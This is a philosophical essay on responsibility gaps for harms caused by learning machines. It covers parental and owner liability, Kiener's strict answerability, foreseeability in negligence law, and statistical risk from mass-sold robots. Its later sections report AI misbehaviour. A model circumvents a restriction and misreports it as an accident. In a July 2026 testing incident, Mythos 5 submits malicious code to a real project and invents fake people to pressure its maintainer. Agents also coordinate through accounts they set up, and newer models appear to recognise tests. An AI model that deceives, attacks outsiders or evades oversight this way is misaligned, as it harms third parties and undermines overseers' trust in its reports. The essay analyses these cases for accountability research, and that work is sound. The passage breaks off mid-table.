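### The Crumbley convictions

Parents seem to be the best candidates for blame without fault, because people sometimes condemn them for what their children have done. In a recent example from Michigan, two juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter in 2024, after their 15-year-old son, Ethan, shot dead four students at Oxford High School in November 2021. Before then, no court had held a mass shooter's parents criminally responsible for what their child did, according to Jackson (2026), in *Michigan court hears appeal from Oxford shooter's parents*.

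The juries convicted the parents for their own conduct, not for their son's crime. The son pleaded guilty to murder and received a life sentence without parole, while each parent is serving 10 to 15 years. Prosecutors argued that James Crumbley had bought the pistol for his son a few days before the shooting, that the parents had not secured it, and that they left him at school on the morning of the attack after staff had shown them a violent drawing he had made. The jurors could convict the parents for gross negligence or for failing to use reasonable care to control their child, and both are the parents' own faults.

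The son's act still mattered, because the same neglect could not have led to a manslaughter conviction if he had never fired the gun. The killings made the crime as serious as it was, but the parents' guilt depended on their neglect. If the jurors had believed that the Crumbleys had locked the gun away and had no warning, neither ground would have applied, even though they would still have been his parents.

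On 8 December 2026, the parents' lawyers asked a state appeals court to throw out the convictions (ABC News, *Oxford High School mass shooter Ethan Crumbley's parents ask that their convictions*, 2026). They argue, among other things, that prosecutors withheld evidence that could have helped the defence (Burney, *Oxford High School shooter's parents seek new trial as attorneys argue evidence*, 2026). Winning on that ground would show that the parents' trials were unfair, not that negligent parents cannot be guilty of manslaughter.

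The case supports Lauwaert and Oimann's view that people can be to blame for harm that somebody else does, if they ran the risk of it. But it does not support the idea that a careful overseer takes on the blame for whatever a child, dog or machine does.

### Williams's lorry driver

Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own, is a closer analogy for the careful overseer. Williams used the case to describe "agent-regret", the sorrow of someone whose own action has led to a disaster. Other people will rightly tell the driver that he was not at fault, but Williams says, in a passage that Goetze quotes, that there is still "something special about his relation to this happening". A passenger in the cab might be just as horrified without having that relation to the death.

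Kiener uses the example to argue for a kind of moral responsibility that does not require fault. He says a person is answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

1. The person caused the harm, or contributed to causing it.
2. The person already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

The lorry driver meets both conditions even though he did everything his duty required. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability", borrowing "strict" from the law.

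For Kiener, answering requires the driver to acknowledge his part in the death, not just report what happened as an eyewitness could. He can do this briefly, for example by saying that he did his best and failed, and that the failure was beyond his control. The family is entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it. Unlike someone under strict liability, a careful driver can escape both blame and any duty to pay by showing that he took care, but he still has to answer to the family.

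Kiener's argument for this duty builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that when someone fails to act on a reason, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but does not, he should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in another way, or at least apologise. The lorry driver had a reason to keep pedestrians safe, but can no longer keep this child safe. Kiener thinks the next best thing must include answering to the child's parents, because brushing the death aside would show them disrespect and harm them further.

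An important difference between the father and the driver is that the father did not do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver took all the care anyone could ask of him. Kiener responds that the driver's precautions were meant to keep pedestrians safe and did not. This is plausible, because drivers take care for the sake of the people they might hit. A driver who said his only duty was to watch the road, and that he had done so, would have misunderstood why he had that duty.

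It is less clear that the driver's duty to speak to the parents makes him responsible for the death. Shoemaker, who denies that the driver is answerable, could agree that it would be cruel to walk away. Perhaps the driver owes the parents kindness and information because he is the person best placed to give them. Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive, and presents strict answerability as the best explanation of what people expect after such an accident.

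If he is right, the precedents involve moral duties as well as payment. A dog's owner contributes to a bite by keeping the dog, and has a duty to guard against bites. An owner who sent the victim a cheque but insisted that the bite was otherwise none of their business would meet the legal duty and still fail in a moral one. The same would be true of careful parents whose small child hurt someone. This gives the precedent argument a moral conclusion that Marino and Tamburrini did not claim, though it still does not show that these people deserve blame.

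### The self-driving lorry

Kiener next supposes that an AI system is driving the lorry when it hits a pedestrian. Nobody in this case is quite like the driver, but many people may meet the two conditions. Engineers wrote the software, testers looked for unusual situations in which it might fail, and designers decided what warnings the user would see. Compliance officers, safety consultants and the user also played a part. All of them had a duty to guard against collisions, though the duty required different things of each.

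Kiener gives the example of an engineer, Carol, and a vehicle owner, Dan. Carol's software speeds the vehicle up whenever its sensors detect a clear road, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for one. Dan has bought tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the software accelerates, the tyres slip and the vehicle crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone.

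Kiener thinks Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. He argues that people are either answerable or not, so adding contributors does not make any of them less answerable. The size of someone's contribution can still affect how strong their duty to answer is, and whom the victims should approach first.

He does exclude people whose mistakes had no effect. Suppose Dan's settings make the vehicle speed up and crash, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have caused the same crash if Dan's settings had not. Carol is not answerable for this crash, because her backup system did not cause it.

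The result is what Kiener calls an "abundance" of responsibility. Nobody can make every engineer, tester, designer and official answer to every victim, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Part of Kiener's solution is for suitable people to volunteer to answer. By volunteering, they give others permission to hold them to it, so it isn't unfair to do so.

The difficulty may be smaller than Kiener suggests, because companies can answer for their staff. A family that had lost someone would probably learn more from the manufacturer's head of safety than from forty engineers who each worked on one component. When so many people are answerable, being answerable also amounts to rather little. A tester who ran one routine check two years before the crash can sincerely say it was done properly, but this probably would not mean much to the family.

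A more basic objection is that even if all these people answer, there might still be nobody to blame. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, makes the general point that closing a gap in answerability need not close a gap in accountability. Kiener replies that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. The movements of the planets leave no gap, because nobody thinks anyone should be responsible for them. Once there is a fair system for making people answer, he sees no further need for blame unless their answers reveal that someone was at fault. He challenges those who believe in a gap to explain what else blame is needed for.

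### Taking responsibility for what one has made

Goetze also thinks people can owe a moral response to harm they are not to blame for. In one example, an angry child at a family dinner pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The other guests expect the child's parents to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If the parents only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

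Goetze explains this with "moral entanglement". Parents are entangled with what their children do, because it is unclear where the parents' influence ends and the child's independent conduct begins, and the same is true of owners and their pets. People who are entangled with a harm have reason to take on some of the duties a culprit would have, such as apologising and making repairs. Goetze gives two reasons for this practice. The first is that victims often need help, and it troubles people when a harm goes unanswered. The second is that the limits of a person's responsibility are unclear, even if philosophers' examples make them look sharp.

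The engineers who build a learning machine are entangled with it because they choose the training data, decide what counts as success and judge when training is complete, even though they do not write the rules it learns. They are also often in the best position to anticipate harm and correct the machine afterwards.

Goetze imagines autonomous drones that mistake a mountain village for an insurgent compound and kill a girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. It may be impossible to show that the engineers are to blame, but they still owe her family an apology, an account of what happened and, if possible, compensation. So do the soldiers and politicians who deployed the drones. The engineers should also change the system, or perhaps give up their military contracts.

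Kiener and Goetze recommend much the same conduct for different reasons. On Kiener's account, the driver is already responsible when the accident happens, whether or not he accepts it, whereas on Goetze's, engineers have a duty to take responsibility, which they might fail to do. Goetze's account also allows for praise. People may congratulate the owner of a dog that rescues a stranger, and engineers can likewise take some credit for the good their machines do, "like proud parents of exemplary children".

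Goetze says that reasons to take responsibility are stronger when the connection to the harm is more important to a person's identity. An engineer who cares only about the salary would then seem to owe the girl's family less than a colleague devoted to the work, which is an awkward consequence for the account. Goetze could reply that the professional role matters, not how the engineer feels about it. But then ordinary professional duties would explain most of what the engineers owe, and entanglement would add little.

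Goetze accepts that the engineers may not be blameworthy. Anyone who thinks the gap is specifically a lack of people to blame can therefore agree with the whole account and still say the gap exists.

### Harm that is only an accident

Some philosophers would accept that nobody is to blame and deny that anything is missing. On this view, which Danaher attributes to Tigard, it is a mistake to demand a culprit if neither the machine nor any human is a fitting target for blame. Both sides of the debate already think this way about natural disasters such as storms, as long as everyone took reasonable precautions.

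Those who believe in a gap need to explain how a robot differs from a storm. *Responsibility Gaps* discusses a definition by Himmelreich that suggests an answer. On his account, there is a gap when something that can act but is not a moral agent does something for which nobody is responsible, though a human who did the same thing would have been. A storm does not act, but Matthias's robot pet arguably does when it gallops through an apartment and injures a child. An adult who did the same would certainly be responsible.

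In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call this way of thinking "the anthropomorphic mistake". They argue that if the robot is not a moral agent, it is better to compare it to a young child than to an adult. People would not blame a toddler who ran into the neighbour's son. If the toddler's parents had been watching carefully, people would not blame them either, and would call it an accident.

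Marino and Tamburrini cited parents to show that somebody can be liable without having control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's comparison with children instead suggests that people have always lived with agents whose actions are sometimes nobody's fault, and have not felt that morality had broken down. But learning machines, unlike toddlers, are designed and sold for profit. If toddlers were too, people would ask much harder questions about whether it was fair to expose other children to them.

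### The argument that the idea of a gap is incoherent

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that a responsibility gap is impossible. They define such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something a machine does, but no human can be blamed for it.

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
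3. Therefore, if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it to someone.
4. In a responsibility gap, blame would be fitting but impossible to attribute, so there cannot be a responsibility gap.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise, "reason implies can". That premise has some appeal, since nobody seems to have a reason to prevent an accident that happened yesterday.

Not every philosopher will accept this principle. In his article on tragic choices, Danaher discusses a doctor who can save only one of two patients. By the similar principle that "ought implies can", the doctor has no duty to save both. But Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams think such conflicts can be real, and that even the best choice may leave a moral stain. Someone who agrees with them might say that a wrongful death can call for blame even if nobody is there to receive it. The comparison is imperfect,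 because the patient who dies had a claim on a particular doctor, and it is hard to see who a demand for blame would be a claim on when there is nobody to blame.

A defender of the gap can more easily reject the definition. *Responsibility Gaps* describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people's strong intuitions require and how much the leading theories can assign. Such a mismatch is not contradictory, since either the intuitions or the theories could be wrong. This definition is also closer to what Matthias meant when he said that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility conflict with "our sense of justice". Although Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's argument makes it hard to believe in blame that is fitting but belongs to nobody, it does not show that people are confused when they feel that somebody should be responsible.

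They also try to explain why philosophers see gaps where there are none. Philosophers sometimes move too quickly, they say, from "something bad happened" to "someone is to blame". A sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes is not to blame, however terrible the result. Philosophers also sometimes overlook indirect blame, which comes from an earlier decision such as driving while drunk. Even someone who isn't present may be to blame for a crash, such as a person who sabotaged the car or engineers whose negligence caused a self-driving car to crash. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, had already argued that every harm done by a machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators.

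Indirect blame also answers the worry that companies will use machines to escape responsibility. If managers deliberately arrange for a machine to do something wrong so that nobody can blame them, they are to blame for arranging it.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people should worry about "control gaps" instead. Moral agents have what they call moral control, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine may lack this ability, but engineers can build it to behave as if it had it. A control gap exists when a machine's control over what it does falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. In practice, such a machine exposes other people to a morally unacceptable risk. The standard may be higher for machines than for people, because people are willing to forgive some of each other's weaknesses.

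A control gap can exist before anyone gets hurt. If a robot pet is likely to run into small children at dangerous speeds, there is something wrong with it on the day it leaves the factory. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that the people who design, make and regulate such machines have a duty to close control gaps, and they describe four ways of doing it:

- making the machine a true moral agent, if that ever becomes possible;
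- giving human operators enough understanding and power to correct it;
- adding safety barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage;
- restricting where and how people may use it, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

Looking for control gaps is more useful to a manufacturer than debating who would be to blame after an accident. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are too quick to say that a control gap in a machine always results from a failure by the people behind it. A robot that keeps learning might become unacceptably dangerous in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. It would then have a control gap, and its makers would have an excuse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could call the resulting injury an accident, since they accept that blameless ignorance is an excuse. Matthias would say that this is the kind of case he had in mind.

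### The wish to punish someone

Many people may feel that something is morally missing after a blameless accident, even if nothing is. This worry underlies Danaher's retribution gap. He expects robots to cause more harm as they do more, even if each robot is safer than a person would be. Their makers will often be neither reckless nor grossly negligent, so people who want to punish someone will find no fitting target.

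Danaher gives several kinds of evidence that people will look for someone to punish. People tend to see an agent behind events even when there is none. Every known human society punishes, and in experiments people will punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off. Research by Carlsmith and Darley suggests that people choose punishments mainly by how serious the wrong was and how blameworthy the wrongdoer is, and that this is often true even of people who say they care more about deterrence.

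Danaher considers whether people could satisfy their wish to find a culprit by punishing the robot. In the television comedy *Fawlty Towers*, Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. People might do the same to robots, especially ones that look human. But they would be tricking themselves into thinking the robot was the culprit, and manufacturers might design robots to attract blame that the manufacturers deserved.

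He also considers making senior managers responsible for their companies' robots, as commanders are for their troops. To show what could go wrong, he cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Allies executed after the Second World War for crimes his soldiers had committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita was allegedly unaware of the crimes. Many people find his punishment unjust, but few would object as strongly to making a careful dog owner pay a medical bill. This difference is good evidence that ordinary moral thinking separates liability from blame, and that lawmakers cannot create blame by extending a rule about compensation.

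Danaher is concerned about how the public might react. People might pick scapegoats, or lose respect for a legal system that never seems to punish anyone for what robots do. But opponents of retribution might find the public more willing to consider other approaches to crime. Danaher does not claim that anyone who deserves punishment would escape it, and he grants that someone who believes in giving people exactly what they deserve would find no gap.

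There have been small signs of such anger. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2019) reports that people in a city near Phoenix then threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

Kraaijeveld uses Isaac Wiegman's account of the evolution of anger to argue that such feelings are not a guide to who deserves punishment. Anger makes people feel that a wrongdoer should suffer, whatever the consequences. According to Wiegman, humans evolved this emotion because punishing others had useful results, such as deterring them. If he is right, people would feel that punishment was deserved even if nobody ever deserved it, so the feeling is not evidence of desert. Kraaijeveld concludes that when a robot has caused harm and there is no clear culprit, people should take responsibility for controlling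 these feelings, just as they should try to control their unconscious biases.

This argument shows at most that anger is poor evidence that someone deserves punishment, and a retributivist might have other reasons for thinking that some people do. It also doesn't refute Danaher's prediction, since an unjustified feeling can make people lose faith in the courts as easily as a justified one. Kraaijeveld's argument is a stronger objection to defining a gap as a mismatch between intuition and theory. If people's intuition that someone must be responsible comes from anger, the mismatch may be real but give us no reason to look for a culprit.

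Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, also doubts that Kraaijeveld answers Danaher's worry about public trust, and thinks Peter Königs has a better reply. Königs points out that courts can impose sanctions to prevent future harm, and that these sanctions, such as a large fine for a careless manufacturer, may also satisfy the public's desire for justice. The public might not be content, however, if there were nobody to sanction or if only a company were penalized. Danaher notes that after the financial crisis of 2008, many people wanted individual bankers to suffer, not just their banks.

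### What would settle the matter

The disagreement is easiest to judge in a case where everything after the injury goes as well as it can. Suppose the robot pet has hurt the neighbour's son. The manufacturer pays for his treatment and limits the speed of every robot it has sold. Its engineers explain to his parents how the robot learned to gallop, and the owners apologise. An independent investigation finds that everyone involved had taken proper care.

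If the boy's parents are owed nothing beyond liability and answerability, then these two together provide everything anyone could reasonably want from responsibility, and there is no gap worth worrying about. If the parents are owed something more, those who believe in a gap have to say what it is. They also have to explain why the parents of the child whom the lorry driver killed are not owed it too, since nobody thinks careful drivers create a responsibility gap. Sparrow's distinction between isolated accidents and a regular absence of responsibility might explain the difference, but ordinary traffic also kills people regularly, and some of those deaths are nobody's fault.

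Studies of real victims could test Danaher's prediction. If most families accepted an explanation, an apology and a remedy, there would be less reason to fear scapegoating or a loss of trust in the law. But such studies could not show who deserves blame, because a family's forgiveness or anger does not prove whether the manufacturer did wrong.

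## Whether the harm is foreseeable

Matthias thinks the manufacturer of the robot pet could not have foreseen the boy's injury, because no robot had ever galloped before. He is right if the manufacturer had to foresee a gallop in this particular apartment. But if it only had to foresee that a robot moving around a home might run into a child, almost anyone could have foreseen that.

### Harm of a foreseeable kind

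Negligence law usually asks whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not exactly how it would happen or how severe it would be. A leading British case is the House of Lords' decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh went on a break, leaving an open manhole covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys aged eight and ten took a lamp into the tent to explore. The lamp fell into the hole, paraffin vapour exploded, and the younger boy was severely burned.

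The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim because nobody would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords disagreed, reasoning that a child who plays with a paraffin lamp may well burn himself, so the workers should have guarded against burns. It was no defence that these burns came about in a way nobody could have predicted.

It can be difficult to decide whether two harms are of the same kind. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, the Court of Appeal considered a factory accident in which a worker knocked a lid into a vat of extremely hot liquid. After a delay, the heat caused a chemical reaction in the lid, and the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. His lawyers argued that burns from a splash were foreseeable, so burns from an eruption were too. The court found against him because nobody knew at the time that the lid's material could react this way. The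 boy in Edinburgh had won his case, though he too was burned by a known source of heat.

Some lawyers prefer to ask whether the harm came from the risk that made the conduct careless. Giving a child a loaded gun is careless because the child may shoot someone. If the child drops the gun and breaks a toe, the adult was still careless, but the injury did not come from the risk of a shooting. On this test, the robot's gallop is like the exploding lamp. Selling a robot that can move at any speed among small children would be careless because it might hit one of them, and the robot did hit a child.

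This does not show that the manufacturer was careless. It only takes away one excuse, that nobody had imagined galloping.

### Fifty thousand robot pets

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 50,000 robot pets, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of injuring someone. On these invented figures, it should expect 0.05 injuries a day, or about 18 a year. If the injuries are independent, the total will usually be between 10 and 27, and the chance of a year with no injuries is about one in 84 million. The manufacturer can therefore be almost certain that its robots will hurt some people this year, without knowing whom or when.

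An owner with one robot has about a 0.04 per cent chance of an accident each year, or one in 2,700. Even an owner who knew this could reasonably expect never to see one.

Having more robots does not by itself give the manufacturer a stronger reason than the owner to prevent accidents. Suppose an average injury costs £20,000 and a speed limiter costing £2 per robot per year would prevent all injuries.

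| | Manufacturer | One owner |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 50,000 | 1 |
| Average wait for an injury | 20 days | About 2,700 years |
| Average cost of injuries per year | £365,000 | £7.30 |
| Cost of speed limiters per year | £100,000 | £2 |

The speed limiter is worth its price for one robot as well as for 50,000. An owner could never discover this by watching a single robot, but the manufacturer would receive an accident report about every three weeks. If neither limits the robot's speed, the manufacturer is much easier to blame, because it could have known that the limiter was worth installing.

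A dog owner seems to have more reason to expect an injury than this imaginary robot's owner does. From a survey covering 2001 to 2003, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that dogs bit about 4.5 million Americans a year, and that about 885,000 of them needed medical attention. The country had a little over 60 million dogs, so there was roughly one bite needing medical attention a year for every 70 dogs. The estimate is old and depends on people's memories. However, dogs have no manufacturer that could collect reports of bites and correct every dog at once.

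Matthias would object, as he did about elevators, that such statistics guarantee nothing about a given machine. That is true, but the knowledge condition does not require a guarantee. The manufacturer decided to sell 50,000 robots that learn, and a forecast of 18 injuries a year is what it needed to know to make that decision well. It made no separate decision about this robot in this apartment. If it had the forecast, it could honestly tell the boy's parents that it had not known their child would be the one hurt, but not that it had no idea such an injury might happen.

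A company that expects injuries must consider, before the first accident, whether the risk is fair to impose. It is not automatically to blame for the injuries, because the risk may have been fair.

The calculation also assumes that the rate of injury stays the same, which may not be true of learning machines. If the robots keep learning, last year's figure for robots that walked may be a poor guide to this year's robots that gallop, so the manufacturer would have to keep collecting reports and look for changes. The best version of Matthias's objection is that a statistic about past behaviour is useful only if the machine keeps behaving in roughly the same way.

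The other assumption is that the injuries are independent. Robots that run the same software may all fail at once. Suppose the robots are normally harmless, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a faulty update that makes them injure 1,825 people. The average is still about 18 injuries a year, yet in 99 years out of 100 nobody gets hurt. The manufacturer could no longer be almost certain of an injury in any given year, but it would have good reason to test each update on a few hundred robots first.

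AI companies have begun to publish rates of this sort. *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Anthropic's model Mythos got around a restriction and then told its operator that this had been an accident. Anthropic put the frequency at less than 0.0002 per cent of the model's responses. The post points out that even such a small fraction can amount to thousands of cases when enough people use the model; a billion responses could include up to 2,000.

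### Harm of a kind nobody foresaw

A harm that nobody foresaw even in kind is harder for Matthias's critics to explain. Suppose the robot pet learns that a child pays it more attention at night if it whimpers. The child keeps getting up to comfort it and after some weeks becomes ill from lack of sleep. A manufacturer in 1999 might have tested the robot carefully for collisions, trapped fingers and overheating batteries without thinking of this.

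In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann concede that there may be a responsibility gap in such a case, but argue that it need not be a moral problem. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent the same thing from happening again, and a programmer can do this by correcting the machine, even if nobody deserves punishment. Another purpose is to affirm the victim's worth, which they think people can do in other ways, such as holding a funeral for a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon.

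Lauwaert and Oimann's point about prevention is convincing as long as the programmer can find the fault, and they admit that some systems may be too complex for that. Their point about funerals is less convincing, because people also hold funerals for those who die of old age. A funeral honours the dead person without acknowledging that anyone wronged them. Lauwaert and Oimann could answer that if the danger was unforeseeable, perhaps nobody wronged the person who died.

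Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, tries to find someone responsible even for harm that people failed to foresee through no negligence of their own. In one example, a care-home robot helps residents stand up, adapting its pressure and speed to each of them. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

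Porter traces responsibility back to the people who delegated the task to the machine, including the manager who put the robot to work and the people who designed and approved it for that work. Porter accepts that they lacked control and knowledge when the robot hurt Tom, but treats delegation as an exception to the rule that responsibility requires both. Tom's injury is therefore attributable to them, which means that others can judge them morally for it.

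Whether they are also blameworthy is a separate question, for which Porter sets a strict standard. They are to blame if they were negligent, if they considered only the likelihood and severity of the harm and left moral values out of the decision, or if the purpose of using the machine did not justify the risk. A care home that used the robot only to save money might be to blame even if its safety checks were excellent.

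A machine that pulls people to their feet can obviously hurt their shoulders, so only the details of Tom's injury were unforeseeable. The same is true of Porter's self-driving car, which hits a child because the striped shadows of trees confuse its sensors. In an example closer to the hardest case, a seventeen-year-old is using a robot assistant to write an essay on the Holocaust, and it supplies increasingly graphic accounts of medical experiments on children. The student has flashbacks for weeks. The developers had worked to keep racist and sexist language out of the system, but apparently had not considered that accurate historical material could do harm.

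If we apply Porter's account to the whimpering robot, the child's illness is attributable to the manufacturer and the owners, but it is much harder to see why they would be to blame. People cannot weigh a risk they have not thought of, except by making some general allowance for surprises. If they made that allowance and the toy was worth having, they are responsible but blameless. Matthias could accept this and say that the gap in blame remains.

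In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane asks, from a legal perspective, who can foresee what an AI system will do. Courts developed the idea of foreseeability for human behaviour. People can usually guess how others will act because they have similar bodies and upbringings and share a good deal of common sense. AI systems often sound human but go wrong in ways that no human would, so ordinary users' guesses are unreliable. The systems' makers at least know to expect surprises. The paradox is that they could foresee many more harms if they spent enough time and money on testing, but they currently have the least incentive to do so.

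Rane therefore wants responsibility to depend on whether each person involved acted responsibly, given what they knew about the system's tendencies. Courts would presume that AI is less predictable than humans and unsuitable for uses where it could seriously harm people. A maker could rebut these presumptions by, for instance, publishing full analyses of how its system behaves or showing that independent experts had tested it on realistic uses.

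Rane's proposal has to rely on what a maker should have known as well as what it did know. Otherwise a company could protect itself by testing as little as possible. With that addition, the proposal makes the hard case rarer. If the manufacturer had lent the robot to fifty families for three months, somebody would probably have complained about the whimpering.

But testing cannot reveal everything, and knowing that there will be surprises is too general to satisfy the knowledge condition. Every inventor knows that a new product might do harm in some way nobody has thought of. This knowledge does support a duty to keep watching the machines after selling them and to be able to change or recall them. A manufacturer that ignored months of complaints about whimpering would be to blame for the children who fell ill in the meantime, though the first child's illness might still be nobody's fault.

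### The July 2026 incident

A recent case shows how hard it can be to tell an unforeseen kind of harm from an unforeseen detail. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how good several models were at cyberattacks. The agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 such actions.

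In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, it then invented several people online and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

The institute had made some of this possible by deliberately giving the agents internet access so they could download tools, and by switching off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. The institute says it did not anticipate that an agent would use the internet to target real people. It had accepted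 the risk of open access with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

Anthropic also had some warning. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company as saying of an earlier model that reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent". In a September 2026 report on four other incidents, in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic says it had already described milder forms of the same problems, such as an earlier model searching for users' login details. But the company's tests before release did not show that the problems were this serious. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and that had no solution within the rules. Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July,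 two days after the institute had discovered its own and too late to warn the testers.

The kind of harm was foreseeable, though the details clearly were not. The institute says it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. But open internet access is risky for an agent with hacking skills and no filters because it might attack something real, and that is what happened. The invented people, like the explosion in the manhole, were an unexpected way for that harm to come about. The institute also admits that it failed to revisit its judgment about the risk, which suggests that it had already recognised the risk. According to the report, the institute already uses finer controls on network access in all its other evaluations, which suggests that the precaution was practical.

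This was harder to foresee than it looks in hindsight, and later experiments give some support to Rane's view of ordinary expectations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study from the institute itself, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 had kept a summary of its work during the original run, and the researchers added facts to it showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, though most people would expect the added facts to stop it. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

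A human employee who says that something would hurt a stranger will usually not do it a moment later. Expecting the same of Mythos 5 would have been understandable but badly wrong. The researchers could discover the pattern because they had time, full access to the model's written reasoning and, most importantly, knowledge from an incident of what to look for.

Both organisations have answered for what happened, at least in Kiener's sense. The institute stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert and a week later published an account that included its own mistakes. It contacted the people affected and has since shared its records for outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes.

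Anthropic's first response was vaguer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a statement that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about safe testing. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company later accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed, and paused some outside cyber evaluations. Its October 2026 assessment covered the model's conduct in detail.

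The institute's account identifies no individual as at fault, and since the attack failed, nobody has had to work out who would have been liable if it had succeeded. The Record reports that this and similar incidents have raised questions about liability. Even so, the case does not look much like Matthias's gap. The maintainer has a reasonable complaint against an institution that made the familiar human mistake of letting an old judgment stand for too long.

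### After the first incident

A dog's first bite puts its owner on notice that it may bite again. Published incidents can do the same for AI models, as this one soon did. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested it in simulations for this sort of conduct. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked people outside the exercise more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Anyone who now gives it open internet access in a hacking test, without filters or supervision, could hardly call an attack on a stranger unforeseeable.

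A model's failure gives broader warning than a dog's bite, which is evidence about only one dog. Every copy of a model comes from the same training, so one failure is evidence about all of them. It can also be evidence about other companies' models. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and found that six of them sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent.

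The warning also goes out of date much faster than one from a dog's bite, because companies replace their models every few months. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3 per cent of runs. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test. A low measured rate is therefore weak grounds for saying later that nobody could have foreseen an attack.

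Whether an incident makes later harm foreseeable also depends on who hears about it. AI companies and testing institutes can hardly claim to have missed these reports. A small firm that uses an agent to keep its accounts may never have heard of them, and it would be harsh to treat it as if it had. Rane responds that makers must tell the public what their systems can foreseeably do. A maker that kept quiet would then bear more responsibility than a customer who did not know.

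It is also unclear how far the lesson extends beyond hacking tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their experiments provide no evidence about other situations, and both the institute and Anthropic stress that the conditions were unlike ordinary use. On the narrowest reading, the reports give people reason to expect only that models may attack outsiders during such tests. On a broader reading, they show that a capable agent with a difficult task may deceive people to finish it, which would matter to anyone who lets an agent send emails unsupervised. The broader reading seems fairer for companies that build agents, because they have seen milder versions of the same behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic, for instance, reports that another of its models went along with price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical.

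In the July incident, one agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had set up. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Nobody had asked about this possibility beforehand. If it had led to serious harm in July, the institute might have had a good excuse, but since August people who run many agents at once have had less of one.

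## Whether learning machines differ from children, dogs and employees in ways that matter

The precedent argument relies on learning machines being enough like the children, animals and employees that people already answer for. Some differences threaten this argument. In the July 2026 incident, for example, one AI agent left instructions for later agents, which a dog cannot do. But a difference can also count against the overseer. If a machine is easier to control than a dog, its overseer has less of an excuse when it hurts someone.

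| Difference | Precedent it affects | Effect on the overseer's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Employees can be to blame for what they do | Employers | Weakens the case for blaming the overseer in the machine's place, but not the case for liability |
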